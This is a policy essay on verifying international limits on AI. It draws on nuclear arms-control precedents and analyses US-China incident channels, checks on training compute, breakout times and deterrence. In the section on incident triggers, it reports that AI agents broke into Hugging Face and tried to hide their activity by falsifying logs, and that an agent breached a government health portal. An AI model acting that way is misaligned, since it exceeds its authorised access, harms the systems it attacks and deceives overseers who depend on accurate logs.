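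Iran had to act before sanctions were lifted. It dismantled about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled a reactor core with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that the work was complete, and the United States and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions the same day. The remaining limits on the number of centrifuges were to last ten years, and those on the purity and quantity of enriched uranium fifteen.

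The deal also had a provision, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. If a member complained of a serious violation and the parties could not settle it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto their return.

Snapback was a remedy for Iranian cheating, but the deal broke down because the United States left it. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying. It waited a year and then dropped its commitments in five steps, ending in January 2020. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and in July 2024 the American secretary of state put its breakout time at one or two weeks. Britain, France and Germany triggered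 snapback in August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

Snapback restored the sanctions, but Iran kept what it had learned about running advanced centrifuges. A staged agreement on AI would have the same weakness. A government can resume chip deliveries or declarations of its training runs after stopping them, but nobody can take back published weights or a training method that an inspector has seen.

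### A ladder for AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, then the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and finally countries would cooperate. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match it.

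The stages are ordered by how many parties must consent. A company can admit evaluators on its own. Coordination requires its competitors to agree too, and American antitrust law makes companies wary of agreeing to hold back products. Cooperation between countries requires the consent of governments, above all China's. The evaluators could also verify coordination between companies, because a company that slows down will want to know that its rivals have done the same.

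Governments could climb a similar ladder, from reporting incidents to declaring large training runs, admitting inspectors and accepting caps.

| Stage | Entry condition | Check | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Each government makes its own companies report serious incidents, and both agree on what counts | Victims, journalists and intelligence agencies notice incidents that a government kept quiet | Stop sending reports, at little cost |
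| Declared training runs | The incident channel works, and the parties agree on a size in FLOP and a list of chips | A joint body compares records of chip use with chip inventories | Stop declaring, though the other side keeps what it has learned |
| Inspections | Declarations have matched inventories for an agreed time | Inspectors visit sites and sample chips | Expel the inspectors, which itself warns the other side |
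| Caps on training | Inspectors can find a violation well before the violator finishes | All of the above, plus a search for hidden sites | Resume training, perhaps within weeks |

Each stage gives more assurance than the one before but requires revealing more secrets. MIRI's draft treaty would skip most of the stages and move to caps and inspections within months, because MIRI considers the danger too urgent for a gradual approach. The argument for going gradually is that each stage produces evidence about whether the next would work. But a government that plans to cheat in the last stage has every reason to comply with the earlier ones.

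### Where Washington and Beijing stand

China and the United States are trying to reach the first stage. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold formal talks on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

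The presidents confirmed the plan in Washington that week. Both governments promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. The White House referred to "super intelligence" and a next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council referred to AI and an exchange "in November". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the State Council's version. Neither text defines an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

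Experts interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American government's international broadcaster VOA, suggested different triggers for using such a channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

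The difference affects which incidents of 2026 a trigger would cover. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger would cover this attack, but Chan's might not. According to Australia, an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal. A trigger limited to computers in the two countries would not cover that case.

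Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, the US government might learn about a runaway agent from the news and have no information to pass on.

By mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said that contact still ran mainly through senior officials. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. This would add usefully to the first rung, since inspectors would need some common tests to judge each other's models.

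After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It concerns the use of AI in war, so it would not limit the training or spread of models. The dispute over chip exports remained open, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, with preparations still running through the trade talks.

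The tariff truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and if the trade talks fail, the AI channel could fail with them. A dedicated technical staff, which Triolo suggests, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes, would make the channel less dependent on relations between trade ministers.

The national security magazine War on the Rocks (2026) describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand. They are not arms control because they restrain nothing and have no verification. The Cold War precedents are fairly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added permanent centres for exchanging notices, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres'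 work to cyber incidents. However, such measures are easy to drop. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this kind.

The hotline also did not quickly lead to limits. SALT I came nine years later. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told a panel that the September results may already be near the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to concede anything.

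### Checking a declared training run

Verification first becomes technical at the second rung. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a model agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain number of FLOP. Large runs would remain legal as long as they were declared. Daley calls this a bargain over warning, which is weaker than a cap but easier to accept. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access to a site when they did not match. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

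The comparison would work much like the IAEA's accounts. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 H100s, each averaging 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 40 per cent of its peak. Over 90 days they can do

50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the operator declares one training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and says it used another 6 × 10^25 to serve customers, about 5 × 10^25 remains unexplained. The chips may have been idle, which the electricity meter can show because busy chips draw far more power. If the meter shows they were busy, the secretariat can ask the operator what they were running.

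A meter cannot show what the chips were computing, and a cheat would probably disguise training as service to customers. Traffic between the chips is a useful clue, because training one large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas a group of eight or 16 can serve customers by itself. The clue is weaker for the later rounds of training, in which many small groups of chips work through practice problems much as they would answer customers.

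Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a stronger check in 2023. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of the training run. An inspector could pick some chips, read their fingerprints and check that the fingerprints match a run the developer has declared. To test the log, the inspector would rerun a short stretch of training from one saved version of the weights and check whether it produces the next.

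Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a tenth of a data centre's chips are working on a hidden run, the chance that 30 chips picked at random all miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If the hidden run uses only one chip in a hundred, inspectors need to sample about 300 for similar confidence. Sampling is thus good at finding large violations in declared data centres, but it cannot find undeclared ones.

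The secretariat would need the inventory for that. It would start with the chipmakers' sales records and follow each chip through customs declarations, registers and certificates of destruction. The inventory would have to be very accurate, because 10,000 chips are 0.05 per cent of a world stock of 20 million, and an error of 1 per cent would be 200,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in under five months. The first inventory would miss smuggled chips even if every government were honest, and Daley adds that it would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services.

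### What inspectors would learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare mainly because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is complying, but the more it sees, the more it learns about weaknesses it could exploit in a war. If the inspecting side needs more access than the inspected side can safely give, no agreement is possible, even when both would be better off without the arms race.

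Iraq in the 1990s is one of their cases. UN inspectors had to visit sites belonging to Saddam Hussein's security services because Iraq hid documents there. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, as newspapers revealed in 1999. American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' buildings in December 1998. Saddam therefore had good reason to fear inspectors, whether or not he had anything left to hide.

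Daley's essay opens with the 1963 negotiations between Washington and Moscow over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed some on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would tolerate, not on a scientific calculation, and the Soviets also considered how many visits by possible spies they would accept. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

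In AI, the secrets at risk would be commercial as well as military. A record of how much computation went into a model, combined with the model's test scores, would show how efficient the developer's training methods are. Advance notice of a large training run would let a rival know when to expect the next model. A precise register of data centres and their power supply would help a saboteur as much as an inspector, and some American strategists openly recommend sabotage as a deterrent.

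Daley argues that in AI these problems make each other worse. Better analytical software lets inspectors find more violations in the same records, but it also lets them infer more about matters outside the inspection. The inspected side then has reason to hand over less, which leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. He concludes that improving one part of a verification system can make another part worse.

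His argument seems right about raw records, but it applies less to checks that yield only a yes or a no. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments to measure the plutonium in a container and show inspectors only a green or a red light, to keep the warhead's design secret. The equivalent for AI would be a sealed computer, checked by both sides, that reads a developer's training log in the developer's own building and reports only whether the run matches the declaration. Daley mentions chips that could prove cryptographically how they had been used without disclosing the training process. Both sides would have to trust the sealed device, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

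Another old technique is to check what passes through a factory's gate without going inside. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for 13 years outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet ones outside a plant in Utah. They measured and sometimes X-rayed what came out, without access to the assembly lines. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips that enter and leave, read the electricity meter and check that no fast cable joins the building to another, which would tell them the size of the site and little else.

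Neither technique helps if one side expects a few months' head start to become permanent, because that side has no reason to warn anyone. Daley's bargain therefore requires both governments to doubt that a temporary lead will last. Evidence on capability lag puts open models a few months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that leads in AI erode quickly. Governments might still refuse the bargain, because they could expect leads to last once AI does most of the research.

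### Verifying limits on research

Training runs need many chips, but research into better methods can be done with few. Some proposals, including MIRI's, would restrict that research too, which would be much harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP each, which eight chips can do in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and MIRI's own threshold for registering chips is 16.

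But small experiments are not enough to reach the frontier. Developers report that many ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, and some of the most important innovations help only at scale. A hidden group could collect promising ideas but would have trouble finding out which ones work.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify compliance, grouped by whether they are meant to find secret projects, watch companies that have declared themselves, monitor how declared chips are used or keep dangerous methods from spreading. Most rely on people. He ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a secret project, and suggests paying them and offering asylum to them and their families. The American securities regulator, which also pays whistleblowers, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

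For declared companies, he proposes resident auditors, like the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could also regularly sign statements that nobody in the company is doing forbidden work, so that a cover-up would require many people to lie.

Arms control offers a stronger tool. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, perhaps because governments fear embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, or demands for inspections in return.

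Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level, a figure he calls speculative. As AI systems do more of the research, counting and interviewing scientists will help less, because anyone can copy such a system and run it in secret. But few people would object to constant surveillance of an AI system that does research.

### How long a cheat would need

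A cap on training is worth having only if inspectors can find a violation and governments can respond before the violator finishes. The IAEA plans its visits the same way, aiming to detect the removal of highly enriched uranium within a month because a bomb-maker might need only weeks to use it. For AI, the equivalent of those weeks is the time a government would need to complete a forbidden training run on hidden chips.

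Suppose a country hides 10,000 H100s and wants a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so in a year the cluster does

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP,

and the run takes about eight years. But if training methods keep improving, the country would do better to wait and begin with better ones. Let D be the length of the run with today's methods (7.9 years), a the factor by which the necessary computation falls each year, and s the number of years the country waits. The total time is

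T = s + D / a^s.

Waiting longer shortens the run but delays its start. The total time is smallest when the country waits s = ln(D × ln a) / ln a years, where D is how many years the run would take if it started now and a is the factor by which methods improve each year. If methods improve threefold a year, the country finishes soonest by waiting two years and then training for 11 months, about 2.9 years in total. If they improve sixfold, it finishes soonest by waiting a year and a half and training for seven months, about two years in total.

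| Hidden H100s | Methods stand still | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 years | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 9.5 months | 9 months |

The figures assume that the hidden chips run without interruption, that the country gets no more of them, and that nobody finds them. They also assume that the country keeps the methods it chose when training started. If it could switch to better methods halfway without losing its work, the totals for 10,000 chips would fall to about 2.1 and 1.5 years.

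The most important assumption is that the cheat gets better methods, which requires someone to develop them and then leak or publish them. If a ban on research slowed improvement to 30 per cent a year, breakout with the 10,000 chips would take about 6.6 years, more than twice as long as without the ban, even if many small groups evaded it.

According to the table, inspectors who find nine out of ten hidden chips gain about two years if methods improve threefold a year. But the cheat's best strategy is to wait before running the chips, and during the wait they can sit in a warehouse, where they use no power and give off no heat. The cluster would draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much as a small town, only during the last 11 or seven months, when satellites and electricity companies might notice it. An inspection system that looks only for running data centres therefore has far less warning than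 the total suggests.

A government could also cheat openly. If it expelled the inspectors and put one million declared H100s to work, it could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. This is less dangerous than a secret programme if its rival has a similar number of chips, because the rival would know at once and could start its own run. A country with only 100,000 chips would need more than nine months for the same run. China might therefore see a cap that leaves all chips in place much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as an arrangement the other side could abandon with far less harm to itself.

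The limits on Iran were meant to keep its breakout time to at least a year, even if it expelled the inspectors. For a training run of 10^27 FLOP to take a year, each party could keep only about 79,000 H100s ready for use and would have to disable or lock up the rest. The five largest American owners alone hold more than 100 times that number.

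## Whether the tracks strengthen or weaken one another

One track can depend on another. A cap on training that left a year to detect cheating, for example, would require the parties to lock up most of their chips first. Similarly, dismantling nuclear warheads left plutonium cores that somebody had to guard. One track can also replace another, as when removing the uranium from the Ulba plant meant that nobody had to improve the locks there. And one can undermine another, because defences that keep a rival's spies out of a laboratory also stop the rival from seeing whether the laboratory is keeping an agreement.

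### Did arsenal cuts help non-proliferation?

Experts still dispute the political effect of cutting nuclear arsenals. According to the linkage argument, when the nuclear powers disarm, other states become more willing to forgo nuclear weapons and to help enforce nonproliferation rules on others.

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, collected the arguments for and against a link between the two and grouped them by what might influence a state: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology. The link could be direct, as when members of India's elite cite China's weapons as a reason India needed its own. It could also be indirect, because states that think the nuclear powers have broken their promise to disarm may refuse to help with enforcement, which makes it easier for others to get the bomb. Sceptics answer that regional rivalries matter far more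 than the size of the big arsenals. Some even fear that American cuts would lead allies to doubt American protection and build their own weapons.

In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a 2013 Belfer Center policy brief, Knopf concludes that a visible commitment to disarmament would on balance help non-proliferation, though the effect is "likely to be modest". He argues partly that there must be some link, of varying strength, because each side can point to countries that the other side's theory does not fit. We can learn little from this argument about how strong the link is.

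His argument from fairness is stronger. Governments without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers keep asking them to accept new duties, such as wider inspections or limits on enriching uranium, without having kept their own side of the bargain. Psychological research suggests that people who feel cheated often withhold cooperation even at a cost to themselves. On the reverse link, Knopf led a project on security guarantees and found that allies tend to judge Washington by the relationship, the extent of defence cooperation and whether it consults them, rather than by the size of the American arsenal.

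Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the linkage argument statistically by comparing the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave others sensitive nuclear help, and how they voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence that arsenal size was related to any of these. After he accounted for security, economic and political factors, it explained little or nothing of the remaining variation. The result held when he used other measures of the arsenal and when he analyzed subsets of the data.

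This finding doesn't settle the question, for several reasons. The American arsenal has only one size in any year, so 67 years of data give a single curve that rises until the 1960s and then mostly falls, and much else in the world changed over the same period. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a modest effect would be hard to see. Security Council votes are also a poor measure of resentment about fairness, since five of the 15 seats belong to the nuclear powers. And Knopf had already argued that other governments pay less attention to warhead numbers than to policies, such as whether the US Senate ratifies the treaty banning nuclear tests, so a study of warhead numbers could miss what influences them.

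Kroenig's result is equally hard to reconcile with the belief that large arsenals discourage proliferation. Senator Jon Kyl and Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, had called a strong American force "an essential discouragement to nuclear proliferators". Acton and Perkovich (2009) replied that the huge American arsenal had stopped neither North Korea nor Iran.

The historical record is just as mixed. *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (Scheinman, 2020) points out that North Korea and Iran sped up their programmes while the United States and Russia were making deep cuts. In the same period, the treaty's members extended it indefinitely and adopted the Additional Protocol, and South Africa gave up the bombs it had built in secret. Scheinman explains the known cases of proliferation mainly by the security fears of the states involved. He finds the harm from a lack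 of disarmament easier to trace than the benefit from progress. States have withheld support for stricter rules as leverage, and sensible proposals, such as making the Additional Protocol compulsory, have stalled for years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours cuts, cites a similar warning from a bipartisan American commission in 2009 that without further steps some countries "may not show the nuclear restraint the United States desires".

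Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every few years to review it, and these conferences tend to succeed when arms control is going well. The 2026 conference fits the pattern, since it failed three months after New START expired, but the immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main sticking point was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, and Iran would not accept it in a text that no longer condemned the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for Washington and Moscow to start talks on a successor to New START, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported.

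The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail, and each time the members had deadlocked over one region. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found the members still split over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

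Cuts therefore seem to have done little to dissuade states that wanted the bomb. They probably mattered more to the many states that did not want it but whose consent the nuclear powers needed for tougher inspections. If AI is similar, restraint by the leading countries would not stop a determined entrant, but it could make Malaysia or Brazil more willing to police data centres for those countries.

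### A strategy without reductions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), the best-known American strategy for advanced AI, does not include reduction. Its three parts are deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness, and competitiveness means building more chips. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

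Hendrycks and his co-authors call the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state seemed about to gain AI that would let it permanently dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this would deter every state from trying. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, go on to open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

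The parts are meant to support each other. Non-proliferation is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors, but controls on chip smuggling also help deterrence, because a rival cannot threaten a secret data centre full of smuggled chips. Competitiveness keeps a country from depending on chips that a war over Taiwan could cut off.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and each side would expect the other to continue in secret. They also reject a single national project to reach superintelligence first, because such a project would be easy to see and attack and would invite the sabotage that MAIM describes.

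Critics have concentrated on the deterrent. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that MAIM depends on states seeing each other's progress, which is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. Radar detects a missile launch within minutes, but an algorithm that halves the cost of training may go unnoticed outside the company. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also doubts the deterrent.

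Sabotage also has less effect on model weights because they can be copied. Developers regularly save the weights during training in case chips fail. Suppose an attacker destroys a data centre halfway through a month-long run, and the latest saved copy is a day old and stored elsewhere. The developer loses the chips and a day's computation, but it keeps its know-how and can resume training as soon as it finds other chips. An attacker would have to keep striking, or strike nearly all of the rival's large data centres, to hold the project back for long.

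*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to critics of MAIM by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into a permanent advantage without acting. On this view, threats of sabotage will come whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and the useful question is how to make them stable. This is a fair reply to critics who reject MAIM as dangerous, but a weaker one to those who doubt that states will see the danger in time, since a threat that comes too late, or over a harmless project, deters nobody.

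### What the omission costs

Leaving out cuts to the stock of chips probably weakens the strategy only slightly. Better algorithms would make up for a 10 per cent cut in about five weeks, but the owners would still have lost useful machines.

Leaving out caps is more serious, because a deterrent works best when everyone knows what would trigger it. Without an agreed limit, each government has to decide for itself whether a rival's new data centre is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial project. Limits and deterrence supported each other in the nuclear case. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves open to attack, so that neither could hope to strike first and survive. Each also knew from SALT I, signed the same day, how many launchers to expect from the other. A declared ceiling on training runs could also support MAIM,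 since a run above it would be a clear warning.

Caps on ready chips would also give a rival time to try gentler ways of stopping a training run. A government with a million H100s could finish a very large run within a month. A rival would hardly have time to notice, complain, threaten and then interfere covertly, so it might go straight to missiles. With less than a tenth as many chips, the same run would take a year. Reducing the number of ready chips is one of the few ways to create the time that a strategy of gradual escalation needs.

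The harm from unfairness is harder to judge. *The NPT confronts emerging multipolarity* names fairness as one of four essential elements of the nuclear regime, along with wide membership, adaptability and enforcement. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, other countries would watch their ports and data centres while the leading countries build as much as they like. Most governments would probably still help keep AI weapons from terrorists, who threaten them too, but they would have less reason to help when the target is China. The leading countries can get help without making cuts by offering chips in exchange for inspections, as in Belfield's scheme. But China makes its own chips, so it would be more likely to ask what the United States was giving up.

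### Several routes to one capability

How much each track adds depends on how an entrant might get in. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that over three years an entrant has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model's weights and a 20 per cent chance of getting enough chips to use them at scale. It needs both, so the chances multiply:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

Now suppose that it could also download a good enough open model, with a chance of 30 per cent, or train one itself, with a chance of 10 per cent. It needs only one of the three routes to succeed. The chance that at least one does is

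1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.433, or about 43 per cent.

| Change | Theft | Open model | Own training | Chance that the entrant gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| Halve the chance of stealing the weights | 5% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Stop theft completely | 0% | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| Halve the chance of a good open model | 10% | 15% | 10% | 31% |
| Rule out a good open model | 10% | 0% | 10% | 19% |
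| Stop theft and rule out a good open model | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

*Illustrative chances over three years, assuming that the routes are independent.*

Controls on separate routes make each other more valuable. The total depends mostly on the easiest route. Perfect security at every laboratory would cost tens of billions of dollars and lower the total by only six points, whereas halving the chance of a good open model would lower it by twelve. Security still helps, and it helps more if no good open model is available. Stopping theft would then lower the total by nine points, from 19 to 10 per cent.

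Controls on the same route, by contrast, partly replace one another. When the entrant has a 20 per cent chance of getting chips, halving the chance that it steals the weights lowers its chance of success through the theft route by five percentage points. If better chip controls have already cut the chance of getting chips to 10 per cent, the same security work lowers it by only two and a half points. A government with a limited budget might therefore reasonably concentrate on whichever control is cheaper.

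Chips are a special case because more than one route needs them. Suppose that stealing a model and developing one at home require the same fleet of chips, that the entrant has a 20 per cent chance of getting the fleet, and that with it each route would have an even chance of success. The two routes together then give the entrant a 15 per cent chance, and including the open model brings the total to about 40 per cent. Halving the chance of getting the chips lowers the total to 35 per cent, while halving the chance that theft succeeds lowers it only to 39 per cent. This is a good argument for putting chips at the centre, as Belfield and Hendrycks and his co-authors do.

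Chip limits do not stop anyone who needs only a few chips. A group that wants to run one stolen copy can rent 16 H100s, so its chance of succeeding by theft is the full 50 per cent. Its total chance is then nearly 70 per cent, and halving the chance of theft would lower that to 53 per cent. The best mix of tracks therefore depends on whether the feared entrant is a state that wants a large fleet of agents or a criminal who needs to make only one request.

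The weakest assumption is that the routes are independent. An entrant that finds one route blocked will try harder on the others. Suppose chip controls close the training route completely but raise the chance of a good open model from 30 to 40 per cent. The total becomes

1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46,

which is worse than the 43 per cent without the controls. The controls stop helping once that chance passes 37 per cent. A side effect of seven points is enough to cancel the complete closure of a route.

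### Denial and the rival's response

Denial can have the side effect of pushing a rival to make its own chips. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons after 1946, when the US Congress passed the McMahon Act and ended the wartime sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain. Within months the British government decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952. The United States resumed cooperation in 1958. Britain might well have wanted a bomb anyway, and the refusal probably slowed it down, but for several years the United States had little say in how a close ally built its bomb.

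In AI, denial could also undermine verification. Inspectors can begin an inventory of a country's chips with Nvidia's sales records if the country buys from Nvidia, but only the country's own records cover chips made in its own factories. So the more denial pushes China to make its own chips, the harder it becomes to count the world's stock.

Supporters of the controls can answer that Chinese chips were still a small share of what the world added in 2025, and that Beijing was already funding domestic chip factories before the 2022 controls. Any serious agreement with China would have to cover those factories anyway, and an advanced chip plant is large and hard to hide. These answers are good for the next few years but get weaker as Chinese output grows, which is a reason to seek an agreement on counting chips while most of them still come from a few foreign suppliers.

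Denying rivals chips may also encourage them to publish weights. A Chinese company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its model's weights so that customers can run it on their own hardware. The company gives up some revenue but gains users and free improvements from engineers abroad. If this is a large part of why Chinese companies publish, American chip controls have been encouraging the easiest route in the table.

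There is little evidence that chip scarcity encourages developers to release their models openly. Meta published its Llama models although it had plenty of chips, and a newcomer has good reason to give its product away whatever its supply of hardware. In October 2026 Beijing drafted limits on the export of leading models while the American chip controls were still in force, so scarcity evidently does not force a government to favour open release. Still, even a small effect could matter. A government that tightens chip controls should at least consider whether it is also making open release more attractive, and perhaps offer an incentive for restraint, such as licensed chips for developers that test their models before publishing them.

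### Cuts and the followers

Reductions have the opposite problem, since other countries may not join in. Miasnikov (2015) disputes Kroenig's complaint that other countries were building up their arsenals while the United States "slashed" its own. The Russian arsenal has shrunk by a similar proportion since its peak. China's has grown, but mostly after the American stockpile had almost stopped shrinking, so American cuts are a doubtful explanation.

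AI followers are much closer behind, with open models trailing the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, depending on the measure. If the American companies stopped training while the others carried on, the others would catch up within about that time. The lead of closed models also gives defenders a few months to repair software with a better model than most attackers have, and a one-sided halt would erode that advantage.

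One reply is that the halt could be mutual. New START limited both parties equally, and MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China the same thresholds and vetoes. This is right in principle, but reductions would then have to wait for verification that does not yet exist.

Followers owe part of their speed to the leaders, whose models and results they learn from. A follower that catches up has nobody left to copy and has to learn from its own failed experiments. A halt by the leaders would therefore slow the followers somewhat, though nobody knows by how much. China's developers are skilled enough to keep advancing, so a leader that paused alone would be relying on this slowdown to keep its lead.

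Knopf's reverse link has an AI counterpart too. Allies that rely on American models might build their own if they thought the United States was falling behind or would not share. In June 2026, though, they were alarmed by the letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, not by a reduction. Knopf found that allies care more about being consulted than about the size of the arsenal, and the same is probably true of AI. Washington could limit its own training and keep its allies, as long as it told them first and kept their access open.

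### Fewer sites and bigger targets

A model's weights are less likely to leak when fewer organisations hold them, so the securing track favours consolidation. Belfield takes this furthest, proposing a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies that would train frontier models at a few heavily protected sites. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He thinks it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or by one government.

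People who worry about the concentration of power fear that if one organisation had the only frontier models, whoever controlled it would have a large advantage over every other government, company and citizen. Competition between laboratories protects customers and gives critics somewhere else to work. A single project would end that competition, and its secrecy rules would make abuses harder to expose.

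A single joint project would also be a target for sabotage. An attack that disabled one of ten laboratories would delay a tenth of the work, while the same attack on the only laboratory could stop all of it, and a rival that feared being dominated would have a much stronger motive to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors raise this objection against a single national project, and including allies answers it only in part. Beijing may find an American-led partnership without China no less threatening than an American project.

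Concentration has an advantage here, however. MAIM depends on seeing what rivals are doing, which is difficult, and a few large, declared sites are much easier to see, and easier to inspect, than many scattered ones. A partnership that invited Chinese inspectors to count its chips and read its electricity meters would give Beijing an alternative to sabotage. Without such access, concentration leaves the rival with a conspicuous target and little knowledge of what happens inside it.

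The partnership's members could limit the concentration of power by separating the training of models from their use. The partnership would guard the weights, and many competing companies would sell services based on them. The members could also divide the keys that unlock the weights, so that no government could use a new model without the others' consent.

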